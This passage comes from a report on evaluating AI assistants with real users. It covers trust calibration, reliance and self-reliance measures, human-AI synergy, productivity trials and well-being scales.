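In that experiment, trust fell although the assistant had not changed. Trust can rise for equally poor reasons, such as a warmer greeting or a well-known logo. Evaluators therefore have to check trust scores for calibration, Lee and See's term for the match between trust and capability.

Lee and See also say that people may base their trust on what a system does (performance), how it works (process) or why someone built it (purpose). The label in Liu and colleagues' experiment gave information about purpose at most. Calibrating trust can also mean lowering it. When an assistant is poor at a task, users are right to distrust it, and a redesign that makes them more suspicious of its scientific references may be an improvement.

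A simple way to measure calibration is to ask users how many of ten answers on a subject they expect to be right, then check ten answers. Suppose the true figure for questions about medicines is seven, and users of the old version expect eight while those of a redesigned version expect nine. The redesign has raised trust but doubled the error. For each kind of task, evaluators should calculate the size of each person's error before averaging. Otherwise, users who expect ten and users who expect four will cancel out and look perfectly calibrated as a group.

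### Recording a first and a final answer

Even a well-calibrated estimate is an opinion about the assistant in general. Someone can know that three answers in ten are wrong and still accept the wrong three. To observe reliance itself, researchers use a procedure that Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, took over from research on human advisers:

1. The participant answers a question alone.
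2. The participant sees the assistant's advice.
3. The participant gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first.

The questions need known answers, so that each first answer, piece of advice and final answer is either right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the assistant or on themselves. Older measures count these cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that the traditional approach records over-reliance when a person was wrong, received the same wrong advice and stayed wrong, even though the advice did not change their answer.

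The remaining four combinations give two measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of useful corrections that people accept:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{person wrong, assistant right, person switches to the right answer}}{\text{all cases with person wrong, assistant right}}$$

Relative self-reliance is the share of bad advice that people resist when they had the right answer already:

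$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{person right, assistant wrong, person keeps the right answer}}{\text{all cases with person right, assistant wrong}}$$

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. Evaluators need both because someone who always follows the assistant scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while someone who never changes their mind scores the reverse.

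Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw the words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 30% without these explanations and 39% with them, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 72% without them and 69% with them, which was not a statistically significant difference.

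Without explanations, people accepted 30% of the advice that would have corrected them and 28% of the advice that misled them, so they hardly told the two apart. They mostly kept their first answer. This is not surprising, because people are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews. The researchers read the 72% of misleading advice that people rejected as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice, but the similar acceptance rates suggest otherwise. With explanations, the rates were 39% and 31%, a slightly wider gap.

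The same check is useful when someone reports that a feature "improves appropriate reliance". *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice based on several kinds of data, found that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the study found no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

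Asking participants for a first answer changes the task. People who have already worked on a question may defend their answer, or may be better prepared to spot a mistake. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered relative AI reliance in their experiment. The procedure also differs from ordinary use, since few people draft their own message before asking an assistant for one. Researchers can instead estimate the first answers from other people who answered the same questions without help, but then they can't tell what any particular user would have answered. Still, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a first and a final answer. Of the 22, 20 relied on lay people or crowd workers, so there is much less evidence about professionals doing their own jobs.

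### Two assistants with nearly the same accuracy

Suppose an evaluator compares assistants A and B in this way and gets the following results for cases where the person and the assistant disagreed.

| | Users of A | Users of B |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, assistant right: switched | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Person right, assistant wrong: held firm | 10 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
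| Relative self-reliance | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Final answers correct | 90 of 140 | 88 of 140 |

The final answers are nearly tied, but users of A gave up a right answer 30 times, compared with 12 times for users of B. Users of A accepted 80% of the good advice and 75% of the bad, so they followed advice almost regardless of its quality. Following the same number of suggestions at random would still have given them about 87 right answers. Users of B accepted 60% of the good advice and 30% of the bad. Random choice would have given them about 71 right answers, so their 88 right answers reflect judgment about which advice to follow. However, they were too reluctant to accept advice and turned down 40 corrections they needed.

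Both groups would have done better by following the assistant every time, which would have given 100 right answers. B's users are worse off for their caution if the assistant stays this accurate, but that caution protects them if it is given harder questions.

### Matching the errors

How much it protects them depends on how often the assistant is wrong. A has a small lead in the table only because the assistant was right in 100 of the 140 disagreements. If each group's two reliance rates stayed the same, four more errors by the assistant would put B's users ahead. If the assistant had been right in only 40 disagreements and wrong in 100, A's users would have finished with 57 right answers and B's with 94.

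The kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. If B's wrong answers were absurd and A's were plausible, B's users would keep their own answers more often without being any more careful. Both groups should therefore see the same questions, with right advice on the same ones and the same wrong conclusion on the others. The evaluator can then vary the feature being compared, such as the wording, the explanation or how confident the assistant sounds. For example, each assistant can argue for the wrong conclusion in its own words, which is important for assistants trained on human preferences because that training may make wrong answers more convincing.

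An assistant's errors can also be biased in one direction. For example, an assistant that calls too many reviews fake will mislead a suspicious user more than a trusting one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same two reliance measures to biased advice and warns that a system's bias may interact with the user's own.

Natural error rates often give too few wrong answers to study. Schemmer and colleagues' system was 86% accurate, so they chose reviews on which it was right half the time. This gave them enough errors, but participants received much worse advice than the system normally gives. An evaluator who wants to know how people will do with the actual product has to run a second test at its natural error rate, and should keep the two results separate.

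### What decision theory adds

The two reliance measures describe how people behave, but not how much loss each fault causes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance can also lead to contradictions. When a person with an assistant does worse than the assistant alone, researchers conclude that people rely on it too little, but the same researchers often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which means people rely on it too much.

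Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the assistant's answer when it differs from one's own. They then compare the users' actual score $P$ with three reference scores:

- $R$, the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of everything on the screen
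- $R_m$, the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the assistant exactly as often as these users did
- $R_0$, the score from always following the assistant or never following it, whichever is better

The two losses are

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - P}{R - R_0}$$

For assistants A and B, if an ideal decision-maker could spot every error, then $R$ is 140 and $R_0$ is 100, so that person would get 40 more answers right than someone who always followed the assistant. Users of A followed it 110 times (80 good suggestions and 30 bad). The best possible score at that rate is 130, from accepting all 100 good suggestions and only 10 bad ones. Users of B followed it 72 times, and the best possible score at that rate is 112.

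| | Users of A | Users of B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 79% | 51% |
| Best score at that level | 130 | 112 |
| Actual score | 90 | 88 |
| Reliance loss | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Discrimination loss | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Ideally, users would follow the assistant in 71% of cases, because it was right in 100 of the 140. Users of A follow it about that often but in the wrong cases, so telling them to trust it less would do little good. They need help recognizing weak answers. Users of B lose more from a general reluctance to follow the assistant, and might improve if someone told them how accurate it is.

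These figures are rough because even an ideal user could not detect some errors, so a realistic $R$ would be lower. Guo and colleagues handle this by calculating an upper and a lower bound. They also use payoffs instead of counting right answers, so a mistake about a drug dose can count more than one about a film title. When the person and the assistant were about equally likely to be right, choosing the wrong one counts for little.

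Their reanalysis of published experiments shows that this can change the conclusion. In one experiment, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help with questions from a law school admission test, and suspected that explanations failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. People did follow it too often overall, but nearly all the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another, Lai and Tan asked people to identify fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from adding human judgment. An experiment like that can't show whether people and an AI work well together, however carefully reliance is measured.

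### How well reported trust predicts reliance

Questionnaires are a much cheaper alternative to experiments of this kind, and trust scores moderately predict how often people follow advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a questionnaire about trusting beliefs and intentions correlated at 0.425 with following the AI's recommendations, which accounts for 18% of the variation between people. The same scores correlated at −0.29 with using the underlying evidence, so people who trusted the system more tended to use the material that could have shown it was wrong less.

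How often people follow advice does not show whether they follow it when it is right. Schemmer and colleagues found that people with higher trust accepted more useful corrections but also gave up more right answers. Both links were statistically reliable but tiny, with standardised coefficients of 0.06 and −0.05. A rise in trust would therefore push users slightly towards the pattern of assistant A. In the same experiment, explanations raised relative AI reliance by nine points, but average trust barely changed (4.45 without explanations, 4.40 with them, on a 7-point scale), so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the effect. Participants rated their trust after the task, so their experience of it may have shaped the ratings.

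Low trust did not protect people from persuasion in Liu and colleagues' experiment, in which a chatbot argued against each participant's opinion on government surveillance or social media. Attitudes shifted substantially in every group, and the people who thought they were talking to a Chinese model shifted about as much as the others, despite their lower human-like trust.

Raees and Papangelis conclude from their review that impressions such as trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. On this evidence, an evaluator can use a trust questionnaire to help explain behaviour, such as why some people never open the assistant, but should not report the answers as a substitute for observing what people do.

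### An over-reliance task with impossible suggestions

Scoring observed reliance requires a known right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions may lack one. Researchers at Google DeepMind avoided this problem by planting suggestions that nobody should accept.

The task came at the end of a larger experiment in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether personalising the assistant would make people rely on it more. The 992 participants talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions. One kept no information between sessions, one received summaries of the earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a survey the participant had filled in beforehand.

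After the last conversation, participants had to list alternative uses for a paperclip. They expected 10 cents for each plausible use, up to 20, and another $2 if all 20 were plausible. An optional assistant window offered 20 ready-made suggestions, and participants could copy as many as they liked. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router or marking a page in a book. The other ten were supposed to be impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread or extending a wifi signal. The researchers measured over-reliance by counting the impossible suggestions in each participant's final list. In the end, they paid everyone the full bonus.

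Personalisation made no detectable difference to how many of the ten impossible suggestions people accepted. Compared with people whose assistant had no personal information, those whose assistant remembered earlier conversations accepted 0.12 more on average, and those whose assistant had the survey profile accepted 0.17 more. Both estimates had a standard error of 0.20, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about half a suggestion, and a large effect on this task is unlikely.

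The memory group accepted, on average, about half a plausible suggestion more than the group without personalisation (0.48, p = 0.027). This result was exploratory, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct it for the many comparisons they made, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it holds, it would mean that the memory group used more good advice without using more bad advice.

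The null result deserves some caution too. Everyone saw the same suggestions, none of them about relationships, so the task tested whether five days of personal conversation affect how people behave in an unrelated task, not whether they accept bad advice about their own lives from an assistant that knows them. Some of the "impossible" uses are also debatable. The list includes picking a deadbolt lock and starting a fire, and participants who had seen either done in a film may have been relying on the film rather than the assistant. Since nobody listed uses before opening the window, the researchers can't tell which suggestions changed anyone's mind.

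In questionnaires from the same five days, ratings of the assistant's competence, usefulness and closeness rose from session to session in all three groups, including the one whose assistant started afresh each day. A rating from day five is therefore not comparable with one from day one, even for the same assistant. After the first session, both personalised groups reported being less willing to take the assistant's advice than the group without personalisation (d of about −0.4). Memory can't explain this difference, because the memory group's assistant had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that it may be due to the different instructions given to the personalised models.

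People in the memory group and the group without personalisation also felt less comfortable asking other people for advice at the end of the experiment than at the start, while those in the survey-profile group did not. This drop is worth following up, but every group used an assistant, so the experiment can't show that using one caused it.

Planted errors could also work for personal advice. An evaluator could give participants a written account of a quarrel like Hanna's and have the assistant draft a message that accuses the friend of something she never did, according to the account. Participants can reasonably disagree about how firm or gentle the message should be, but none of them should send the false accusation, so the evaluator can count how many leave it in.

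## Measuring how well people and assistants work together

The users of assistants A and B would have done better by following the assistant every time, but nobody could have known that from only their final answers. Measuring joint work therefore requires scoring the person alone, the assistant alone and the two together on the same kind of task.

### Augmentation and synergy

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, make two comparisons with these scores. Augmentation is the pair's gain over the person alone, and synergy is its gain over the better partner. If $P$, $A$ and $T$ are the scores of the person, the assistant and the two together, then

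$$\text{augmentation} = T - P \qquad \text{synergy} = T - \max(P, A)$$

| | Person | Assistant | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70 | 80 | 76 | 6 | −4 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | 14 | −4 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | 9 | 9 |

A company with the results in the first row could truthfully advertise that its assistant raises people's scores by 6 points, without mentioning that the assistant alone scores 4 points higher than people working with it.

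The other two rows are real results, which Vaccaro and colleagues take from an earlier experiment. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same for both tasks, but only the bird task produced synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it. Two tasks aren't enough to establish this, but results from a wider set of experiments fit the same pattern.

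To get the three scores, an evaluator can divide a pool of tasks at random, so that each person does some alone and some with the assistant and never sees the same task twice. Whether people start alone or with the assistant should also vary, or improvement from practice will look like help from the assistant. Markers should not know who produced which answer.

The assistant's own score is the easiest to get wrong, because it depends on the prompt. If people work from a page of background and the assistant gets only the question, its score will be too low and synergy will look too high. Small samples tend to make synergy look lower than it is, because the higher of two noisy scores is probably a little too high by luck.

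A person and an assistant can have positive synergy and still miss many questions that one of them would have answered correctly alone. If the person gets 70% right, the assistant gets 80% right, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them has the right answer to 94% of the questions. If they score 82% together, their synergy is 2 points, but they are 12 points below what they would score by always choosing the right answer when one of them had it.

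### What experiments have found

In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on older kinds of AI that classify or predict. They measured differences with Hedges' g, a version of the effect size d corrected for small samples. On average, people did better with the AI than without it (augmentation, 0.64), but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone (synergy, −0.23). Synergy was positive (0.46) where people outperformed the AI and negative (−0.54) where the AI outperformed people. It was also negative for decisions (−0.27) and slightly positive for creating text or images (0.19), though the latter average came from only 34 results, too few to rule out zero.

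That review is now dated because chat assistants have replaced most of the systems in it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI only, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, with an average of 0.53 for augmentation and −0.35 for synergy.

The synergy figure is based on 171 of those results, because the other experiments didn't test the AI alone, so more than nine in ten published results can't be used to tell whether the person added anything. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers in English, which tend to lag behind the newest models, and its human checks covered 30 papers at each stage. Results varied enormously between experiments. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of studies found an effect in the same direction, so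 the direction is more believable than the exact size.

### Skill at working with an assistant

An average gain doesn't show which people gain. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) estimated people's ability alone and their ability with an assistant separately, to test whether those who do best alone also do best with help. They reanalysed answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, chosen at random.

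Their model gives person $i$ one ability for working alone, $\theta_i$, and another for working with the assistant, $\kappa_i$. Question $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$, which changes by $\gamma_j$ when the assistant is available:

$$P(\text{right alone}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}} \qquad P(\text{right together}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\kappa_i - \beta_j - \gamma_j)}}$$

When a person's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. Because the model accounts for difficulty, getting easier questions doesn't inflate a person's estimated ability.

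A statistical model that gave each person separate solo and collaborative abilities predicted unseen answers clearly better than a model with a single ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, but three questions give only a rough measure of a person's solo ability. Among people who had answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64, which may well be closer to the true value. Even so, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that solo ability leaves at least 38% of the variation in collaborative ability unexplained.

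People alone got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by about 24 points, and working with Llama raised them by about 16. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but this report calls them augmentation because they are measured against the person alone. With either model, the pairs also beat the average score of the better partner working alone, which is synergy in the strict sense. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone.

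These models' scores differed by 32 points when they worked alone and by about 6 points when they worked with people.

It is less certain what the skill consists of. Riedl and Weidmann had language models score each user's messages for signs that the user was thinking about what the AI knew and needed to be told, which psychologists call theory of mind. Higher scores were correlated with better results when users worked with the assistant, but not reliably with better results when they worked alone. This doesn't show that thinking about the AI caused the better results, because people were not randomly assigned to do it, and a clear message will usually get a better answer whatever its writer was thinking. The correlation remained after controlling for the length and style of messages, which is some evidence against that alternative explanation.

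Conversation may be important. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, including the one with law school admission questions, in which people received fixed advice they could not reply to. There the gains came almost entirely from accepting correct advice, and people with advice did worse than people without it on every question the AI got wrong. The two datasets also differ in their tasks and models, so conversation is only one possible reason for the contrast.

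### Medical advice for the public

Someone with a symptom has to work out what is worth mentioning to an assistant, whereas a quiz question already contains everything needed to answer it. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes an Oxford trial of the first, harder case. The researchers gave scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 online participants chosen to resemble the UK adult population. One scenario concerned a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and another a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital.

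Bean and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to use a chatbot and others to use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or their own judgment. The chatbot users made no better decisions than the control group, although the models did well on standard medical tests when they worked alone. The researchers give three causes: users often didn't know what information to provide, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and the answers mixed good and bad advice, which users struggled to tell apart.

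Participants were acting out someone else's illness. Real patients might describe their own symptoms better, or they might panic and describe them worse. Later models may also be better at asking for missing information. But the trial is good evidence that a high score on a medical exam can't replace a test with users, because $A$ was high and augmentation was about zero.

### Process measures

An evaluator has to look at the conversations to see where the collaboration went wrong, because scores for finished work don't show this. The medical trial suggests checking first whether the assistant asks for the information it needs.

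Evaluations should report both how often an assistant asks for clarification when a question is ambiguous and how often it asks unnecessarily, when the question is clear. An assistant that always asked would score perfectly on the first measure. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B to collaborate and tested it on ambiguous and clear questions about short stories. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 10%.

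The training behind that model tries to reward a reply for where it leads. For each possible reply, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply then earns the average reward of those imagined continuations:

$$R = \text{task success} - \min(\lambda \times \text{tokens}, 1) + \text{judge's rating}$$

Tokens are the word fragments the user reads and writes, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length, and the rating is a model judge's score for how engaging and interactive the conversation was. A clarifying question achieves nothing by itself, but it can earn a high reward if the answer leads to better work.

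Wu and colleagues then ran a trial with 201 crowd workers. Each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement over at least eight exchanges with one of three assistants: the original model, the original with instructions to ask questions, or the trained model. User satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original. Some users of the version with instructions complained that it kept asking the same questions.

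The trial provides useful evidence about satisfaction and time, but weaker evidence about the quality of the writing, because the workers rated their own documents. They gave those made with the trained model an average of 8.5 out of 10. The trial can't measure augmentation or synergy because nobody wrote without an assistant.

The paper's headline gain of 46.3% in "interactivity" comes from simulated conversations in which a language model played the user. A model judge rated each conversation 1, 2 or 3 based on a general impression of how engaging and clear the assistant was, how well it understood the user's needs, and whether it asked relevant questions. Wu and colleagues rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 1. The score does not count questions or corrected misunderstandings, and it does not measure effects on real people.

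The training reward included a judge's rating of interactivity, so a high interactivity score partly reflects what the model was trained to do. In the simulated writing task, the trained model scored 0.92 for interactivity, against 0.62 for the better of the two comparison models. But the finished text's similarity to the article the simulated user wanted rose only from 35.0 to 36.8 on a 100-point scale. Scoring the interaction and the work separately, as *CollabBench* (2026) also does for a cooperative housework game, at least reveals such differences.

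Evaluators need to record separately how often the user has to correct the assistant's misunderstandings, how many turns each correction takes, and whether it lasts. In one of the simulated programming tasks, the original model made several assumptions about how to split a text into words. The simulated user corrected them later, but the final program was still wrong. The number of corrections alone would have looked good, so an evaluator also has to check the result.

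*Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, a blog post, recommends drawing on Clark and Brennan's 1991 account of how people show that they have understood each other. Two signs are an acknowledgement and a relevant next turn. For assistants, a relevant next turn is much better evidence, because a program can produce "I see what you mean" whatever it does next. The post also reports that real users wrote in shorter fragments than simulated ones, changed direction without warning and expressed more emotion. Simulations may therefore leave out the conversations in which misunderstandings are hardest to repair.

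User effort is easier to count, in turns, words read and minutes spent. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* describes a way to plot effort against the quality of the work after each turn, on the principle that with a good collaborator, the user's extra effort improves the work. A user who spends five more minutes checking a contract may be using the assistant well, so the record should separate time spent checking from time spent repeating oneself.

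Finally, an evaluator can note who set the goal, who proposed the options and who made the choice. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. The 2026 review found more augmentation and more synergy where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. However, Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may differ from the others in other ways. An evaluator who looks only at who took the last step can also be misled about who made the decisions. Hanna pressed "send", but the assistant had already decided that the cancellation was part of a pattern.

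### Felt and measured speed

People are poor judges of how much time an assistant saves them. The best-known evidence is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and for nearly all of them METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Defining the tasks beforehand mattered because AI can increase the number of tasks or lines of code without anyone getting more done.

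The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks with AI took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers also reported the measured times themselves, but they did so for each task, and much of the work was screen-recorded, so these times are more reliable than one overall impression at the end. The sample was small and consisted of experts working on large projects they knew well.

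The slowdown is no longer a good estimate of how AI affects programmers' speed. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks with AI took 18% less time among the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that would have gained most were missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and could no longer say how long each task had taken.

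Surveys avoid these problems but again rely on people's own estimates. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work, with medians from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building a low-priority dashboard. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 result.

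A third design gives everyone AI and varies which model they use. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours of human work, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Such a trial should lose fewer volunteers because nobody has to give up AI. But it only measures the newer model's advantage over the older one, so measuring augmentation still requires a comparison with people working without AI.

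### What the person can do later without the assistant

All the measures so far cover only the task itself. An assistant can improve a user's work on that task while the user learns less or gets out of practice. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their pooled results don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. Benchmarks can score whether an assistant's replies support learning, but measuring whether users learned requires testing them without the assistant.

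That test needs a comparison group. The evaluator first tests everyone alone, then randomly assigns people to work with or without the assistant for a few weeks. Everyone then does new tasks of the same kind alone, at the end of the trial and ideally again some weeks later. Suppose both groups score 70 at the start. During the trial, people with the assistant score 76 and those without it score 72. A month later, working alone, the first group scores 68 and the second 74. Compared with working without it, using the assistant raised scores by 4 points during the trial but lowered unaided scores by 6 points a month later.

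Only the starting test shows how much of the 6-point gap is lost skill and how much is missed learning. The assistant's users lost 2 points, while the others gained 4 through practice. An experienced doctor might care mostly about the lost skill, and a student about the missed learning.

METR's experiments timed developers working without AI, but they can't show whether using AI weakens the ability to work without it, because each developer switched between the two conditions and there was no comparison group that had gone without AI. The experiments do show reluctance to work without it. One developer compared doing too much the old way with crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. A developer who dislikes working without AI may still be able to do so, so evaluators should record willingness and ability separately.

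The later test matters more for some tasks than for others. Few people need to remember how they filled in last year's tax form. But Hanna will have other quarrels, some face to face, and it would be useful to know whether a year of having the assistant draft her messages has made her better or worse at finding her own words.

### Whether synergy still matters when the assistant is better

If an assistant scores 98 out of 100 alone and a person scores 70, synergy can't exceed 2 points, and most of the person's changes will probably make the result worse. The objection is that researchers who look for synergy are asking people to interfere with a task they should hand over. The experiments support this objection, since synergy in the 2024 review was clearly negative where the AI was the stronger partner. Vaccaro and colleagues write that, on the performance measured, using a person alone or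 an AI alone would have been better than combining them.

The usual reply is that people still set the goals, check the work and live with the results. These are separate arguments, and not all of them support measuring synergy.

The need to set goals limits where the objection applies. An assistant can be scored on its own only after somebody has fixed the task and the standard for success, as an exam or a benchmark does. Nobody could score the assistant alone on Hanna's message without first knowing whether she wanted to keep the friendship, and she may not have known that until she was asked.

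Evaluators can test whether a person checking the assistant's work improves performance. They should weight errors by the harm they do, as in Guo and colleagues' framework, because a reviewer who lowers average accuracy by a point may still be worth having if they catch the one dangerous dose in a thousand prescriptions. Evaluators also have to plant some serious errors, because people who rarely see a mistake may stop looking.

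There is a moral reason to give the final say to the people who bear the consequences, even if they would choose slightly worse. Laws and safety rules can also require a person's involvement. In those cases, the whole task can't be handed over, so augmentation is the more useful measure.

For a well-defined task with checkable answers and no such constraints, the objection seems right, and negative synergy is a good reason to delegate. But the way people use a strong assistant can still lead to errors. Riedl and Weidmann found that with GPT-4o, the more accurate of their two models, the AI's advice was correct in most of the cases where people ended up worse off, so a more accurate model would not have prevented those errors.

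## Measuring effects on user well-being

AI assistants can affect people's social lives even when they are used mainly for work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 ChatGPT users in the United States, most of whom used it mainly for productivity. They randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, who also reported seeing more people in person. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot. But the longer break had no detectable effect on their mood or broader well-being.

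The result is tentative, because 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Still, an evaluator who measured only mood would have found no effect.

### Choosing a well-being scale

Established scales differ in what people rate and how far back they have to think.

| Scale | What people rate | Period | Could an assistant move it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 | Good spirits, calm, energy, rest and interest | Last two weeks | Yes, with regular use over several weeks |
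| Satisfaction With Life Scale | Their life as a whole | None stated | Rarely, except through a major decision such as changing jobs |
| PERMA-Profiler | Positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment | Mostly "in general" | Slowly, and perhaps only in one part |
| PHQ and GAD | Symptoms of depression and anxiety | Last two weeks | Mainly in people who have symptoms, or who develop them |
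| UCLA Loneliness Scale | How often they feel lonely or left out | None stated | Yes, in either direction |
| Lubben Social Network Scale | How many relatives and friends they are in touch with and can turn to | Contact at least monthly | Slowly, in either direction |

The WHO-5 is a common choice for measuring general well-being. *WHO-5 Well-being Index* (2024) lists its items, which cover how often the person felt cheerful, calm and active, woke up rested, and had a daily life full of interesting things. Each answer scores from 0 ("at no time") to 5 ("all of the time"), and multiplying the total by 4 gives a score out of 100. An assistant that someone uses every day could affect most of these, though it can't do much about some causes of poor sleep, such as a baby waking at night. The World Health Organization (2024) allows copying and adapting the scale for non-commercial purposes, so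 a company should check the terms before building it into a product.

The period a questionnaire asks about matters as much as its content. The WHO-5 asks about the past two weeks, so someone who fills it in before and after a 20-minute conversation is describing almost the same period twice. If the score changes, it is probably because their current mood has affected their memory of those weeks. The WHO-5 makes more sense two or more weeks after the conversation, when it covers only time since then.

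Loneliness and social ties need separate scales. The three-item UCLA scale covers lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. A user who talks to a companion chatbot every evening might truthfully report hardly ever lacking companionship, even if they see nobody. The short Lubben scale counts the relatives and friends whom a person hears from at least once a month, can talk to about private matters, and could call on for help. If loneliness and the Lubben score both fall, the assistant may be replacing contact with other people.

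Other scales overlap more than their names suggest. *Supportive Text Messaging and Peer Support for Patients*, a trial with people leaving psychiatric care, reports a correlation of −0.73 between the WHO-5, a well-being scale, and the PHQ-9, a depression scale. The two therefore share about half their variation, and an improvement on both is not much stronger evidence than an improvement on one.

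For a several-week trial of a general assistant, a reasonable set of measures is the WHO-5, a loneliness scale and the Lubben scale, with a few PHQ and GAD items to detect harm. Life satisfaction and PERMA measures are better suited to trials of several months.

### Outcomes tied to the conversation

General scales are imprecise measures of the effect of one piece of advice. Hanna could make up with her friend and still have a lower WHO-5 score that fortnight because she had flu. Anderson and colleagues therefore recommend also asking, days or weeks later, about outcomes specific to the decision, such as regret, progress towards a goal and the state of a relationship.

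Before the conversation, the evaluator should write down what the user wants, because the assistant may change what they want. For example, a user might say beforehand that she wants to stay friends with someone, and say afterwards that she wants an apology. If the evaluator asked only at the end whether she got what she wanted, they would miss this change.

Regret is easy to ask about ("Knowing what you know now, would you send the same message?"), but the answers are hard to interpret. People tend to defend choices they have already made, and an assistant that makes them overconfident may lower regret without improving the decision. Luck also affects regret, since a sensible message can still get an angry reply. Comparing randomly assigned groups largely balances out luck but doesn't correct for overconfidence, so regret should never be the only outcome measured.

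Specific actions are better evidence of progress toward a goal than a user's general feeling of progress. For example, users are less likely to give an overly optimistic answer to "How many applications have you sent?" than to "How is the job search going?"

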